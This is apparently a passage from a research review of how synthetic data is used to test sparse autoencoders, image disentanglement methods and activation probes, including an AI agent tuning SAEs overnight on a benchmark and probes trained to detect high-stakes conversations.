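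Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the size difference. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained SAEs that also had 3,200 features and 20 active. When all features were equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. Recovery was therefore possible but depended on the SAE's design, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument would suggest.

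When some features were much rarer than others, Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This may be partly due to a lack of examples, since the rarest features appeared only about three times per million vectors. The feature directions also overlap heavily. With this many random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour is typically about 0.36. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own figure is 0.15, which they estimate a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. On that estimate, Korznikov and colleagues' test is harder than a real language model in at least one respect, so an SAE's failure on the test is weaker evidence that it will fail on a real model.

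### Testing the scores used on language models

Testing SAEs only on language models would avoid these questions but depend on weak metrics. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values or restricted to stay near them. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL.

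At least one of these baselines is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees and gain a component of up to 0.6 along a true feature, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, scores that barely change under such restrictions are poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

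Synthetic data can help test the scores used to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the vectors from SynthSAEBench and added a "perfect" one that returned the true directions and values of the first 4,096 features. A good score should rank the perfect SAE first and the others roughly by how well they match the true features.

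Two scores that measure the effects of interventions failed to reliably identify the better SAEs. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on data where two concepts always occur together, then switch off the SAE features for the unwanted concept and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. With ten features switched off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE. With 500 switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). For targeted probe perturbation, researchers switch off the features for one class and check whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the others. With ten features switched off, this score was unrelated to how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones.

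Both scores also fell during SAE training on Gemma-2-2B when 500 features were switched off, as if training made the SAEs worse. This warning sign on a real model is consistent with the failure on synthetic data, and the two results make a good case against using either score. A different synthetic model might not have revealed the problem, though, because the correlation between spurious correlation removal (at its usual setting) and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the benchmark.

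Passing a test on synthetic data is less conclusive than failing one. Scores for detecting concepts with a few SAE features tracked the SAEs' true quality fairly well, but Chanin says that no score can be declared correct for language models with certainty. RAVEL could not be tested this way because it needs a language model that answers questions. The main limitation of SynthSAEBench for studying control is that its vectors don't feed into any later layers, so steering one feature of an SAE with a perfect score might still change several factors in a model's output.

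### An AI agent tunes to one benchmark

Training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes only about 20 minutes. Chanin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the score on its own. In each round, the agent chose an idea, coded it, trained an SAE and wrote a report. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The average cosine similarity with the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

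One of the main changes came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that the agent found online. The SAE first estimates which features are active, reconstructs the vector, and uses the error to correct the estimate. On real language models, this seemed to break the SAE at a correction strength of 0.3. At lower strengths, Chanin couldn't distinguish the effect from noise. Testing one change properly on a language model can cost more than $1,000, because it takes many training runs.

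Chanin suspects that part of the gain came from tuning too closely to one synthetic model. Testing on new examples from the same source, the usual protection, does little here. The program can generate unlimited new vectors, but an agent can still adapt the SAE to fixed properties of the source, such as the shape of the trees, the amount of overlap or the 34 features active at a time. Protecting against this requires testing on synthetic models with different properties, which Chanin planned to do next.

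Tuning can depend on knowing the true features, as it did for the number of correction steps. With more than three steps, the SAE reconstructed the vectors better but matched the true features less well. The agent could see this on the benchmark and stop adding steps, but a researcher working on a language model would see only the better reconstruction.

Bussmann, another SAE researcher, reported that his own agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which drops an active feature if removing it would not harm the reconstruction. This is higher than the supervised probes' 0.974, but that does not by itself indicate over-tuning, because a linear probe classifies each feature separately, while this method can account for other active features that overlap with it. Bussmann had not tested the method on language models either.

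The original comparison of designs seems less vulnerable to this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features, the spread of their strengths and the depth of the trees. In general, Matryoshka SAEs remained best at finding features and Matching Pursuit SAEs best at reconstruction. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose training settings for JumpReLU that worked better on synthetic data, and they modified the Matryoshka SAE's training loss because this improved the results on the benchmark.

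### Simulated and real photographs

Image researchers have compared synthetic and natural data more directly, by photographing real objects under the same conditions as in a simulation. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) built a closed platform in which a robot arm holds a 3D-printed object. They varied seven factors: 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of two joints. They photographed all $6\times6\times2\times3\times3\times40\times40=1{,}036{,}800$ combinations. They also rendered each combination twice, once to look almost identical to the photograph and once in a much simpler style. The three sets of images form the MPI3D dataset.

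In one study, researchers trained 270 image autoencoders, using six methods for separating factors of variation without labels. The models did much better on the kind of image they had trained on. Encoders trained on images from either of two simulations separated the factors poorly in real photographs, even though the photographs showed the same factors with the same values.

Choosing a method in simulation worked better. Gondal and colleagues took the method and settings that scored best on simulated pictures, trained a model with them on photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The selected model scored higher 72% of the time when the choice was based on realistic simulations and 78% when it was based on simple ones (chance is 50%). With three training runs per setting, the difference between 72% and 78% may be noise. Both figures are higher than the 59.3% or less that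 Locatello and colleagues found when they transferred settings between unrelated datasets, though the procedures differ. Having the same factors in both datasets may matter more than making the simulated pictures look real.

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) is a particularly clear example of the difference between transferring a method and transferring a trained encoder. It introduces a method called DEAR and compares it with β-TCVAE on the realistic simulation and the photographs. The table gives Kim and Mnih's least-variance score.

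| Encoder trained on | Tested on | DEAR | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | simulation | 0.954 | 0.580 |
| photographs | photographs | 0.958 | 0.579 |
| simulation | photographs | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| photographs | simulation | 0.557 | 0.344 |

Each method's score on the simulation predicted almost exactly how well it would do after training on photographs. But the encoders trained on the simulation could not be used on photographs, because their scores fell by about half for DEAR and by more than a third for β-TCVAE. Scores fell by a similar amount when encoders trained on photographs were tested on the simulation, so the difficulty isn't simply that photographs are harder.

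Unlike ordinary photographs, these show one object at a time, in even lighting, with every combination of factors equally common. The experiments test what happens when the appearance of the data changes, but they leave out the correlations and unlabelled factors of natural scenes.

### Probes trained on generated conversations

For text, the closest equivalent to a robot arm that sets one factor and holds the others fixed is a person who rewrites a passage. *CEBaB* (2022) uses human-written counterfactual reviews to estimate how real-world concepts affect the behaviour of language models. These reviews are closer to natural text than sentences generated from a grammar, so they are a useful check on results from such sentences. But people, like language models, may change more than the intended factor when they rewrite.

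*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on how probes trained on generated text perform on text that people wrote. The researchers wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Early examples relied too much on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent varied situations first, then write messages in different styles and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word count could classify too easily.

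The probes take the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as input. McKenzie and colleagues tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The best design reached a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. This is good transfer, but less impressive when false alarms matter. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

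The test data were also easier than natural traffic would be. GPT-4o labelled them, and the researchers discarded any conversation that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Manual checks largely confirmed the remaining labels, but a deployed probe would have to handle the unclear cases too.

How well a probe trained on synthetic data works on other data depends a great deal on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests used 6,462 other conversations. Probes trained on the test distributions themselves scored about 0.98 for every concept. But when the generating models received only a general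 description of instruction-following, the probes averaged 0.71, even with 590 training examples. The activations contained the information, so the shortfall came from the training data.

Checkervarty attributes much of the difference between concepts to which forms of each concept the training data covers. For example, a model can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document or adding unrequested details, and a probe trained on one of these failures may not detect another. To measure this, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds, first with generated text and then with samples from the real datasets. The table also gives the share of the usual improvement that remained when the training data excluded the kind used for testing.

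| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real | Improvement kept, generated | Improvement kept, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

The generated data gave the correct ranking of concepts but too high an estimate of how well a probe would transfer from one kind of conversation to another. For instruction-following, the score of 0.80 on generated data would indicate a usable probe, but the score on natural data was 0.59, only a little better than chance. Similarly, simulation in MPI3D was more useful for choosing a method than for predicting how a particular trained encoder would perform on photographs.

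More detailed prompts can improve coverage. Checkervarty described each kind of test conversation to the models that generated the conversations in the table. This is realistic only when someone knows what the deployed model will encounter, so the table's results for generated text are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conversations than the results from the general prompt. All of these experiments concern detecting a factor, and the direction that detects instruction-following in new conversations may not be the one that changes it.

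A small amount of natural data can make up for part of the mismatch. McKenzie and colleagues took probes trained on generated conversations and trained them further on examples from the test distributions that were not used for testing. As few as 32 examples significantly improved the probes. Even with 256 natural examples, probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained on the natural examples alone.
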